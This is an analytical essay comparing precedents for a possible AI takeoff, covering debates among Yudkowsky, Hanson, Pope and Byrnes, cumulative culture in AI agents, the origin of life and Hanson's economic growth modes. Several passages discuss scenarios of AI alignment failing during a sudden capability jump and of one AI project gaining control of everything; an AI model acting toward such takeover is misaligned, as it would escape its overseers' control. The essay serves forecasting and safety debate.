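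Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that humans went from zero to one when they acquired symbolic language and again when they began to build on their ancestors' technology, and that nobody can repeat either step. Physicists already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a cleverer mind could only make those predictions slightly better. Biologists can discover evolution by natural selection only once. Vinding thinks we could understand a superior AI in general terms, using physics, economics and game theory, whereas chimpanzees understand nothing of human science. He thinks the comparison with chimpanzees leads people to overestimate the chance of a local takeoff, because they credit individual brains with the work of whole societies.

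He also questions how much room there is above the best humans. In chess, a beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2882, and he cites estimates of about 3600 for perfect play. Most of that range is therefore below the best human player. Vinding concedes that chess is a limited game. Its rules never change and careful play often ends in a draw, so it has a ceiling that science and engineering may not share.

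Vinding is right that language can't be invented twice. But he also observes that the great leap happened gradually, between early humans and people today, rather than soon after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. This counts against his conclusion. People had language and improvable tools tens of thousands of years ago and still had no physics, so most of the present gap between humans and chimpanzees opened after language and such tools appeared. The growth that followed might go much faster in other minds.

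Yudkowsky had worked through the same dispute in 2013, in a series of objections and replies that begins with how to divide the credit for human achievements. Humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees don't, but the more of this difference we attribute to writing or to the number of people, the less we can attribute to better brains. He compares this to a portfolio that returned 20 per cent overall, where a higher return on the shares implies a lower one on the bonds.

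The obvious reply is that the causes depend on each other. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. If so, the portfolio is a bad comparison, because nobody can divide a product among its factors the way they can divide a sum among its terms.

The sceptic answers that speech and writing still changed how thinking accumulates across people and centuries. If humans have already crossed that threshold, an AI can't gain by crossing it again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way through this change. People can talk, but they can't copy a complete skill into another person's brain or make thousands of Einsteins who share their thoughts, as AIs might.

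The sceptic's next answer is that pooling the first 1 per cent of people's thinking could matter more than pooling the other 99. If a civilisation's success depends on the largest amount of thinking it can pool, a hundred million people who pool nothing have only the work of one mind. Pooling 1 per cent gives them the work of a million minds, and pooling 99 per cent gives them the work of 99 million. Going from nothing to 1 per cent therefore multiplies the total by a million, while going from 1 to 99 per cent multiplies it by only 99. On this measure, a thousand people who pool 1 per cent do better than a hundred million who pool nothing (10 against 1), but a thousand who pool everything do worse than a hundred million who pool 1 per cent (1,000 against a million).

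These numbers are one simple way to get the result Yudkowsky describes, and he notes that the result depends on the assumptions. This would be a bad model of a nuclear pile, where a small loss can stop the reaction.

Knowledge may grow more like the chain reaction in a nuclear pile. Suppose that each generation adds 5 per cent to what it inherits and passes on a fixed share of the total. If it passes on 95 per cent, the next generation starts with k = 0.9975 times as much (1.05 × 0.95), and knowledge dwindles to what individuals can rediscover. If it passes on 96 per cent, k is 1.008 and knowledge keeps growing. A small improvement in copying could then separate a species with almost no technology from one that eventually has a great deal. A species crosses k = 1 only once, but it still gains from better copying afterwards. Over a hundred generations, knowledge grows 2.2-fold at 96 per cent,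 48-fold at 99 per cent and 131-fold with perfect copying.

Yudkowsky's last objection to the sceptic is that printing and the industrial revolution that followed seem to have brought larger returns than speech or writing, which is hard to explain if the big gain came from crossing a single threshold. This objection is weaker than it looks, because industry came about three centuries after Gutenberg and had many other causes, and China had printed books for centuries before that without industrialising.

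People could also argue that humans have crossed a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky finds this less plausible than the argument from communication. Given endless time and paper, a person who can't understand linear algebra could carry out by hand every step of a program simulating John von Neumann and still not understand linear algebra.

He thinks hominins probably did cross important thresholds, but that a species as young as ours is unlikely to be 99 per cent of the way across one, and that it would be very strange if all the big ones were already behind us. He points out that every gain is in some sense a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet inventions keep coming. This is a good reason not to assume that they are about to stop, but it doesn't help estimate how large the next one will be. He also admits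 that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about thresholds.

### Pope and the sharp left turn

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave the name "sharp left turn" to the jump he expects AI to make, in which its abilities suddenly become general but its alignment (the match between its goals and what its developers intended) fails to keep up. He expects such a system to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most skilled feats, as humans mastered rocket engineering.

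Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the human precedent for this argument. He writes that most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Only genes pass to the next generation, and natural selection changes them very slightly.

A brain that makes two updates a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion in the time natural selection takes to make one. Without culture, this learning is lost when the individual dies. Pope calculates that if culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of it, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He thinks individual brains had been improving smoothly all along, and that progress jumped when humans found a way to pass on more of what they learned.

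The figures are only illustrative. Pope chose the ten-thousandth as a cautious guess, and he assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as a whole generation of selection, which nobody has measured. But even if his estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still be a hundred times as fast as genes.

AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training a single large model, instead of training millions of tiny ones and deleting them. They usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each one uses far more computing power than its predecessor. If each uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so inheriting all their training would save only that much.

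Researchers have also tried training methods with one learning loop inside another. Pope describes one that spent 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner loop as on the outer one. Other researchers later removed nearly all of the inner loop's computing and got about the same performance. Pope sees nothing in AI like the factor of a billion that was available to early humans.

He concludes that if we understand why human progress jumped, and the cause is absent from AI, we should stop citing evolution in AI forecasts. He still considers a fast takeoff possible. AIs might do AI research, with progress accelerating sharply once they contribute more than people do, or they might gather their own training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, because neither would release a process many orders of magnitude faster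 than anything before it.

### The replies

Several people replied in October 2023, after the essay won first prize in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. One critic thought that Pope had the biology wrong. Animals already had ways to pass on what they learned, including imitation and parental teaching, and about a tenth of the neurons in some areas of a monkey's brain respond both when it acts and when it sees another animal do the same. If passing on more had been easy and extremely useful, the critic argued, it should have evolved long before humans.

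The critic suggested that the missing ingredient may have been a piece of culture worth passing on. On this view, once such a piece could spread and improve by itself, it began a second evolutionary search, which soon led to fire, trade and other advances. This makes a sudden jump in AI more plausible, because AIs could be excellent at sharing knowledge and still lack the one idea that starts the process.

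The 2024 chimpanzee experiment gives this critic some support. Chimpanzees could pass on a skill that none of them had discovered, so apes may already have partly overcome Pope's bottleneck. But learning by 14 chimpanzees in two groups is far more limited than the transmission of human speech. Another reader objected at the time that imitation conveys what to do but seldom why it works, which people need to know to improve a technique deliberately.

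Another critic objected to the rule that we should ignore evolution. If civilisation had developed in small, steady steps over millions of years, the critic argued, people would surely have lowered their estimate of the chance of a sudden jump in AI, so the jump that did occur must raise it at least a little. This is correct unless we are certain of Pope's explanation. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of it should discount the human precedent heavily but still give it some weight.

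The same critic thought that AIs doing AI research and collecting their own data closely resembled humans developing culture, and saw no reason why many fast copies of a human-level researcher would not speed up research by orders of magnitude. They might, but this second argument is about researchers and computers, and human evolution does not make it any stronger.

The neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope left out most of what makes culture work. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) lists three ingredients of open-ended progress: people produce and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and build new ideas on them. Pope discusses transmission at length but says little about the rest.

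Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. He also disputes Pope's view that an AI can extend its knowledge to a new field only by collecting new data there. He says that in every science, some researchers learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement.

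Byrnes also answers the one-time-gain argument. He imagines a designer who made humans 100,000 years ago, left them alone, and came back today to find ice cream, video games and contraception. He is confident that she would be even more surprised if she left and came back after another 100,000 years. In his view, the process that produced science is still running, and the move from no science to some was only its beginning.

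In January 2025 he thought that no publicly available model had all three ingredients to a significant degree, because a model could not permanently correct its own beliefs as a person or a scientific community can. He expected AI to acquire them, probably over up to a couple of years rather than within a single training run. That would be a fast takeoff by most standards, but slower than the sudden turn Soares describes.

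### What corresponds to culture in AI

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare with what. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, distinguishes an outer algorithm, which searches, from the inner algorithm it finds. When developers train a program to play Pac-Man, the learning procedure is the outer algorithm and the trained program is the inner one. In biology, natural selection is the outer algorithm and the brain is the inner one.

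Byrnes expects engineers to keep inventing learning algorithms themselves, as they did the well-known ones, because these algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and take too much computation to run for anybody to test millions of them. Automatic search suits programs that need little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as those that recognise trucks in photographs. He therefore doubts what people who compare evolution with AI training usually assume, which is that an automatic search will do most of the design work and that what it finds will be intelligent without further help from the search.

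Byrnes prefers to compare evolution with engineers, the human genome with the code they write, and a person's lifetime of learning with the training of a model. He acknowledges that GPT-3 doesn't fit this comparison neatly, because it learns a little from the text it is reading, and that ability came from automatic training rather than from a programmer. He doesn't think this kind of learning is enough for general intelligence.

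The forecast depends on which comparison one chooses.

| Evolution | Lifetime learning | Culture | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | What a model works out during one task | Notes or retraining that carry this over to later tasks | A jump when carrying over starts to work, if models now lose a great deal |
| Engineers writing code | Training | Human writing in the training data | No repeat of the human jump, because models begin with culture; a sudden gain would need better code |
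| Engineers who then leave the AIs alone | Training and later learning | Discoveries that AIs share with each other | Continuing growth without new designs, at a pace set by the AIs |

Pope's argument is strongest on the second row. Byrnes notes that early humans had a chicken-and-egg problem, since speakers need listeners. A language model doesn't have this problem because it starts with a large part of what people have written over thousands of years. It therefore can't acquire culture for the first time.

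The first row is a bigger problem for Pope's argument. A model may work out something useful during a long task and retain none of it for the next one. In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a reader asked whether training models to reason at great length on hard problems had made the evolutionary comparison relevant again. Another answered that it had not, because developers can train on the contents of the reasoning, whereas natural selection responds only to how many offspring an animal has. The second commenter added that, unlike a newborn animal, the model does not start from nothing on each new problem.

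That answer is right about training, but it doesn't cover what models work out while people are using them. How big a jump could come from keeping that work depends on how much of it is now lost. If a company used ten times as much computing to run a model as to train it, keeping all of that work would give the model roughly ten times as much to learn from, which is a large gain but far less than a factor of a billion.

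AIs can also pass on learning in a way that humans can't. A child needs about twenty years to absorb a modest part of what its parents' generation knows, whereas developers can copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, in minutes and without loss. In the earlier calculation, the share passed on is then 100 per cent and a generation takes almost no time. But copying does not create knowledge, and when two copies go on to learn different things, developers can't simply add their weights together. The copies would have to exchange what they had learned through text or further training, which is closer to human culture.

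### Knowledge that builds up among AI agents

In 2024 Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained successive generations of simple agents on tasks such as finding goals in the right order. Each new generation could watch the previous one but eventually had to manage alone. Later generations did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. However, agents that relied too heavily on copying stopped discovering anything.

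Transmission without selection can also degrade what is passed on. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before, and the output deteriorated until it was nonsense. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data avoided this. These results fit Byrnes's point that culture requires people, or AIs, to throw out bad ideas as well as pass ideas on.

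More recent systems do select which versions to build on. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrote its own program. The versions that worked were kept in an archive, and any of them could become the parent of a new version. The agent's success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Without the archive, each version could build only on the latest one, and the agent improved much less.

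Each branch of that archive still learned mostly from its own ancestors. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a whole group of agents shares its experience when producing the next generation. These agents solved 71 per cent of problems on a similar test, compared with 57 per cent for a method with separate branches, and roughly matched the best human-designed system.

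This is fairly literally cumulative culture, and sharing clearly helped. The improvement looks more like Pope's smaller jump than the human one, since sharing gained 14 percentage points over separate branches and the agents roughly matched what human designers had already achieved. In both systems the underlying language model stayed the same, so the agents improved their tools and working methods, much as people have done with brains they could not redesign. The agents could also use automatic tests to check which changes worked. Mathematicians working with pen and paper have to judge that for themselves, and so would AIs in any field where nobody can write such a test.

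## The origin of life as a precedent

Culture accumulates because people copy what others know and keep some of the changes. Molecules were doing something similar billions of years before people existed. Yudkowsky described how this began in *The First World Takeover*, posted on 19 November 2008. He wanted to find out whether he and Hanson disagreed about the past before they argued about the future. Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in it, although he thought life had probably started before Earth formed.

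### The first cumulative search

In Yudkowsky's account, no search in the universe built on its earlier results for about nine billion years after the Big Bang. Some stars burned longer or brighter than others, but they did not pass these qualities on to new stars. How common something was depended on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted. Finding a one-in-a-trillion accident would have required looking through about a trillion samples.

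This changed with the first replicator, a molecule or group of molecules that caused copies of itself to form. It may have been a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, a few dozen bases (chemical letters) long. Yudkowsky supposes that its chance of forming was 10^-30. That is roughly the chance of assembling one particular strand of 50 bases at random, since there are four kinds of base and 4^50 is about 10^30. If it then made ten billion copies of itself, the chance of finding the pattern by sampling things at random from planets with tidal pools would be ten billion times higher, or 10^-20.

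He considers the copying errors far more important. A few of the faulty copies were better at replicating, so they became more common, and their own errors were variations on a better pattern. Suppose an improved replicator needs ten more bases, and only one of the four possible bases works at each position. A blind search has to get all ten right at once, which takes about a million attempts on average (4^10). If each correct base helps by itself and the copies keep it, the search needs about four attempts per base, or forty in total.

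In Yudkowsky's view, the amount of living matter was unimportant. A single mountain on the early Earth probably outweighed all copies of the first replicator combined. He imagines replacing several tons of primitive replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The mass of life would fall, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years, and the cells would soon multiply enough to restore the lost mass. If its numbers double daily, a single cell has more than ten billion descendants after 34 days.

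Some readers objected that lifeless processes also search, since lightning finds short paths and cracks spread through the weakest part of a material. Kaj Sotala, in a summary of the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, added that stars form from what earlier processes left behind, so star formation is cumulative in a sense. Yudkowsky had already granted that stars made planets more likely and planets made tidal pools more likely. But a lightning bolt that finds a short path does not help later bolts find one, whereas the next round of copying starts from the better replicator.

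### How large an event

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI with the dawn of life only in size, not as a basis for extrapolation. In the same comment, he explained how someone might have foreseen life without a precedent. Nothing earlier resembled life as a whole, but atoms still behaved as they always had. A sufficiently capable observer could have noticed that some patterns made others more likely, and that one such chain had now formed a cycle.

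Yudkowsky's estimate of how much the origin of life mattered can't be independent evidence of how much AI will matter, because it already includes a forecast about intelligence. He calls the first replicator a world takeover because he expects life to end up shaping the distant stars, not because of its effect on Earth's crust. As one reader pointed out, life has so far altered the surface of one planet. If it ever reshapes the stars, that will probably be because intelligent beings or their machines have spread through space.

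A measure based only on the past would avoid this. Yudkowsky attempts one with his proposed graph of complex order created per unit of time, which has one break for life and another for human intelligence. The obvious unit is the bit. A thing has 40 bits of order if random assembly would produce something as good about once in 2^40 attempts, or roughly once in a trillion. Using this unit requires deciding what counts as good and what counts as a random attempt, and nobody has a standard that covers both a beetle and a bridge. It also requires deciding how to treat copies, because a factory that makes a million identical phones has not created a million designs.

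Yudkowsky himself gave good reasons to distrust easier substitutes such as population, in a post included in his book with Hanson. If a new kind of wolf uses 10 per cent more energy and hunts 20 per cent better, it will replace the old kind. But the same amount of prey will then feed about 9 per cent fewer wolves (1/1.1 ≈ 0.91), so the population falls even though the design has improved.

The complexity of bodies is no easier to measure. In 1966 the biologist George Williams pointed to the "simple" liver fluke, a parasite that swims to a snail, multiplies inside it in several forms, leaves, settles on grass and becomes an adult inside a sheep. It's hard to say whether the fluke is more or less advanced than a frog.

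Other measures give the curve a different shape. *Information theory and FOOM* argues that evolution has been slowing down when measured by information but speeding up when measured by the intelligence it produces. Selection has far fewer opportunities to act on large, long-lived organisms in a given time, and according to the essay, new protein domains, the reusable building blocks of proteins, almost stopped evolving once complex organisms developed.

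Hanson told Yudkowsky that he hoped there were some data to connect Yudkowsky's abstractions to, even if it wasn't the historical record. Yudkowsky answered that a rough theory is good enough for easy questions, such as whether to expect fossil rabbits from before the Cambrian period. Some of his claims are similarly easy to judge. Cumulative search began with life, and people plainly design machines faster than natural selection does. But the graph has exactly two breaks only if nothing between the first cell and the first humans caused a comparable break, and if the rise of human design was sudden rather than gradual. Those conditions are hard to check, and doing so would take measurements that nobody has.

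### One origin and a slow start

The origin of life shows that a new kind of search can begin where there was none, without anyone planning it, but it doesn't show that a search run by machines would go far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky thought the first replicator must have been very improbable, because otherwise life would already be common among the stars. Readers replied that intelligence might be the rare step instead. How lucky the first replicator was matters little for AI, since AI developers aren't relying on an accident.

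If this was a takeoff, it was a very slow one. By the dates Hanson used, 3.2 billion years passed between the first cells and the first animals, or longer if life is older than Earth. The first replicators may have filled their tidal pool within weeks, but that is very different from evolving into animals. Yudkowsky admits that if he had been watching, he might have expected the first replicator to spread to the walls of the pool and stop there.

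Copying errors are part of the reason for the delay. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that they limit the length of the molecules natural selection can maintain. Suppose a strand makes two copies before it breaks up, and each base has a 1 per cent chance of being copied wrongly. A strand of L bases then makes 2 × 0.99^L perfect copies on average, which is the k of this loop. It is 1.21 for 50 bases but 0.73 for 100, and it falls below 1 at about 69. Longer molecules need more accurate copying, but the machinery for accurate copying is made of long molecules. A process can therefore have k above 1 and still be stuck close to where it began.

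Yudkowsky also blames the short-sightedness of natural selection for evolution's slow pace. A change that would speed up later evolution dies out unless it helps its bearers within a generation or two, so improvements to the search process itself were rare. AI developers can plan further ahead, although Yudkowsky complains that civilisation spends far too little on improving how it makes discoveries. The billions of years that evolution took are therefore poor evidence that an AI takeoff would be slow, but they are better evidence that a new and more powerful kind of search need not be fast from the start.

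It isn't clear how abrupt the beginning was, either. If life began when a long RNA molecule formed by chance, the break was sharp, and American Scientist's *The Origin of Life* stresses how large a leap that requires from the chemistry before it. Scientific American's *How Life Arose on Earth* describes the rival "metabolism-first" account, in which chemical reactions became more complex on their own before natural selection and information-carrying molecules appeared. On that account there may have been no single first replicator, only chemistry that gradually got better at preserving and repeating itself. Yudkowsky allows for something like this when he mentions cycles of chemicals that promote one another's formation, but a smoother beginning looks less like the discontinuity he describes.

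He attributes the replicator's victory to a lack of competition. Its search was very poor, but "nothing else in the Universe was even trying". There was also nobody outside to share or trade improvements with. Hanson's account is slightly different. He says that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any others on Earth. Biologists can't easily tell which of them is right, because all known organisms descend from a common ancestor, and they would do so whether its rivals died out or never existed.

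AI developers are in neither position, because they work among billions of people, and other companies and governments can copy a leading project, buy from it, regulate it or attack it. Yudkowsky nevertheless thought AI projects were quite isolated from one another. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he compared them to species, whose members share genes only with each other, because each project wrote most of its own code and used little of what the others had learned. Hanson expected this to change once AI became an industry with common standards and suppliers.

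The single origin of life also did not leave any one entity in control. The first replicator's descendants became millions of species that compete with and eat one another, and the original pattern has probably vanished. Yudkowsky acknowledges that evolution, not the first replicator, took over the world. The origin of life is therefore not a precedent for one AI project ending up in control of everything, because that would require the winner to stay united.

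A reader of the essay raised a different objection. The reader took Yudkowsky to be arguing that surveying the present world is of little use for predicting what AI will do, because a local event that nobody's models include can sweep away everything the models do include. That was true of the first replicator, since an observer would not have known it was possible. But Hanson's models already included a dramatic transition, which he expected computer emulations of human brains to bring about. If people can see roughly what is coming, they are not in the observer's position, and the lesson about unforeseeable events does not apply.

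### The major transitions

Biologists recognise more turning points than Yudkowsky's two. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry list eight.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Groups of molecules in compartments |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA genes and protein enzymes |
| Simple cells | Complex cells with a nucleus |
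| Asexual clones | Sexual populations |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies with castes that don't reproduce |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language |

In many of these transitions, things that used to reproduce independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. A liver cell, for example, has no descendants outside the body it belongs to. Other transitions changed how organisms store or pass on information. The genetic code, the complex cell and language each seem to have evolved only once, while many-celled bodies and colonies evolved several times.

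Yudkowsky was unsure which of these events changed the search itself. He was confident about sex, which lets selection combine genes from different parents. He called cells "a matter of taste", and when he got to DNA he joked that his abstractions were already breaking down. He wrote "Meh, so what" about single-celled organisms with complex cells, though Maynard Smith and Szathmáry give those cells a separate row in their table.

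The complex cell is also the model for recent biological work on AI. Complex cells arose when one microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes of their own and can't live outside the cell, and the cell can hardly do without them. Natural selection now acts on the two together. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing dependence between people and AI could lead to a similar transition.

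According to *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, this would require combinations of people and AI to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection could act on the whole. In the article that piece describes, Rainey also argues that the new part need not start out as an independent organism. The Max Planck Society explains that a lineage may produce the part itself, and people could then easily mistake it for a mere tool or by-product.

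Combinations of humans and AI don't currently meet these conditions. People switch AI systems whenever a better one comes out, and children don't inherit their parents' AI systems as they inherit their mothers' mitochondria. Rainey and Hochberg present the idea as speculative, and according to a press release from the German science news service idw, the outcome will depend more on governments and institutions than on the technology.

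Such a merger would be very different from an intelligence explosion. Neither partner in the complex cell left the other behind, and a merger does not require the AI to design better AI. It would also be slow if it depended on human reproduction, because useful traits take many generations to spread. People could speed it up by copying successful arrangements from their neighbours, as they do with other technology, but an AI that improved itself within months or years would not have to wait for them.

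## Farming, industry and the history of economic growth

Robin Hanson compares past transitions by how much faster they made something grow, rather than by whether a new kind of mind or search appeared. This lets him put the emergence of humans in the same series as farming and industry. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he lists four transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Each began what Hanson calls a growth mode, a long period of roughly steady growth. Unlike the other proposed precedents, this series seems to yield a number for the speed of the next transition.

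### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) studies world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Nobody recorded this in the ancient world, so the economic historian Brad DeLong estimated it from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence. If income per person hardly changes, ten times as many people produce about ten times as much. DeLong's notes for a graduate course, *WEEK 2* (2026), still describe the years from 5000 BC to 1500 as a time when better technology led to more people and not to better lives.

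Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with newer estimates based on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points going back to 2 million BC. He then looked for a few exponential curves that add up to the observed total. In this model, a new economy starts as a tiny part of the old one and grows at its own faster rate. Suppose the old economy produces 1,000 units and doubles every 900 years, while the new one produces 1 unit and doubles every 15 years. After 75 years the new economy produces 32 units, and few people would notice it. After 150 years it produces 1,024, nearly as much as the old one, and from then on total output grows at close to the new rate.

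A sum of four exponentials fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent. The best single hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date (2004 in this case), had an error of 10 per cent. But one of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable way of life and seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore preferred a model with three exponentials and a more flexible way of combining them.

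That model combines an old economy x and a new one y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). If a is 1, the model simply adds them. If a is very large, the faster economy takes over abruptly, and if a is close to 0, the transition is very gradual. Hanson's best estimates of a were 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry, and the model's average error was 1.7 per cent. He suggests that farming replaced hunting sharply because the two competed for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. The speed-ups in this table follow from his doubling times.

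| Growth mode | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brain | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | Output, estimated from population | 224,000 years | 152-fold |
| Farming | Output, estimated mostly from population | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | Output | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

The speed-up for human emergence is the least reliable. Hanson got the first doubling time from fossils, which suggest that the mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years and brain size relative to body size every 50 million. He concedes that this isn't obviously growth in world product. The 152-fold speed-up therefore compares growth in brain size with growth in population, and a different measure of animal success would have given a different figure. The growth rate for the hunting era depends on only three population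 estimates: ten thousand people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC and about four million when farming began.

Counting humans as a growth mode makes their emergence look less like a sudden takeover, because the population in that mode doubled only every 224,000 years. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson argues that the difference between human and primate brains at first allowed only faster innovation, not better performance, and that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture.

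Yudkowsky doesn't measure progress by population. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he doubts that a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as much accumulated thought. Farming interests him because settled life led to regular trade, which led to records of debt and then to writing.

### From past speed-ups to a forecast

If the next transition speeds up growth as much as an earlier one did, the new doubling time will be the present one divided by the earlier speed-up. The present doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing by 246 gives 1.3 weeks and dividing by 144 gives 2.3 weeks, which are the ends of the range in Hanson's paper. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

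The precision comes from the choice of model. The sum of four exponentials starts from a doubling time of 15 years and splits the industrial transition into two smaller speed-ups, of about 15-fold and 4-fold. Hanson's forecasts from this model range from about three weeks (0.05 years) to four years. The two models fit the past almost equally well, but this model's longest forecast is about 90 times the other's.

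Hanson's published estimates changed as he revised the data and the model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email from June 1998, he gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. By 2000, with new figures for prehistoric population, his estimate was weeks. The abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* gives "days, not years", though it adds that the data only "weakly" suggest this. Yudkowsky cites the paper for a range of a month to a year, which falls within the 1998 estimate. That range is also close to the doubling times of some months that Hanson found in a separate model of an economy of machine workers.

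In 2008 Hanson gave a range of a week to a month in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The article starts from a doubling time of 15 years and speed-ups of 60- to 250-fold, but those figures give three weeks to three months. Starting from about six years gives roughly a week to a month. Hanson explains the shorter figure in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, where he says that the industrial transition isn't over and that the economy is slowly approaching a doubling time of six years. But he calculated the 60-fold industrial speed-up from the 15-year figure, and with six years it would be about 150-fold.

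The doubling time of world output has not yet fallen towards six years. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) puts the latest doubling at 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, which is a growth rate of about 3.7 per cent a year. Doubling every 6.3 years would require nearly 12 per cent. A 60- to 250-fold speed-up would shorten the 19-year doubling time to between one and four months.

A forecaster in 1700 who knew the first two speed-ups, 152-fold and 246-fold, could have used Hanson's method to predict the industrial doubling time. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each speed-up gives 6 years and 3.7 years. Both are much shorter than the 15 to 19 years that industry has so far achieved, but far closer than the 909 years predicted by assuming that farming's growth rate would continue. This is a success for Hanson's approach, but in only one case, and the forecaster would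 also have needed to know that a transition was coming.

Hanson tested his models differently, by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The economy grew 37-fold over the next century. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Industry was already transforming the economy by 1900, so this test measures how well the models predicted the course of a transition that had begun, not whether they could predict a new one.

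Hanson's dates for the next growth mode are less persuasive than his rates. He noticed that output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven or eight times under farming, so he asked when industry would have produced as many doublings. In his preferred model this gave 1976 and 1996, both already past when he revised the paper. Using the 16 doublings of the brain era instead gave 2072. He suggests that the number of doublings matters because a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size. He doesn't know what size the next mode would need.

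In a 2008 article, Hanson predicted that if the next transition is as gradual as the industrial one, the economy will be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. It might then grow a million-fold in the following two years. Although Hanson is the best-known opponent of a sudden local takeoff, he expects growth far faster than any in economic history.

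### Three lessons about the next transition

Hanson also draws lessons that don't depend on exact rates. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he calls the transitions to humans, farming and industry a "useful if weak" guide to how often such events happen, how unequally their gains are spread and what causes them.

Hanson first observes that overall growth has sped up greatly, suddenly and for good only three times in the last few million years, although dozens of influences on growth came and went. He grants that AIs able to redesign minds would be something new, but thinks another new influence is unlikely to cause an explosion unless there is a particular reason to expect one from it.

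How rare the transitions are depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Three in two million years is about one every 670,000 years, which makes another this century very improbable. Measured in doublings, there has been one every eight or nine, and by that measure another is already due. Hanson uses doublings to forecast dates, so his point about rarity is better evidence against any one innovation being the cause than against a transition coming soon.

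Hanson's second lesson is that the gains have been shared more equally with each transition. The other hominins died out. Farmers displaced many hunters, but other hunters took up farming. Britain industrialised first, and several other countries copied it within a century. Hanson infers that the next transition should bring only moderate inequality, and that an AI in somebody's basement should not take over the world.

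A reader of Hanson's 2008 post objected that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers. When another reader pointed to present inequality, Hanson agreed that the gap between the world's richest and poorest people was the largest ever, because the richest had become much richer while the poorest were still near subsistence. A transition can therefore spread widely and still leave enormous differences. And if the earlier gains spread because rivals could copy the new methods, the spread of gains from AI depends largely on how easily rivals can copy it, which can't be estimated from a trend of three events.

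The third lesson is that better ways of sharing innovations seem to have caused all three transitions. Language and culture let humans copy what their neighbours knew. For industry, Hanson points to the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Science may have been an early, small-scale form of the new growth mode, with networks of specialists exchanging ideas long before they affected total output. He calls this evidence weak, and it is, since some part of a large economy will always be growing at about the rate the whole economy later reaches. He also takes computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades, as a hint of how fast the next mode could be.

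### One accelerating curve

The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that growth had instead been speeding up all along. People have ideas, good ideas let the land feed more people, and those people have more ideas. If everyone is equally likely to think of something useful, a population twice as large should grow at twice the rate.

Economists call this hyperbolic growth. In the general model, the growth rate is s × y^B, where y is population or output and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If B is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity in finite time. Kremer's version sets B to 1.

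In a comment on the researcher Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before, and all future doublings together take about three times as long as the next one.

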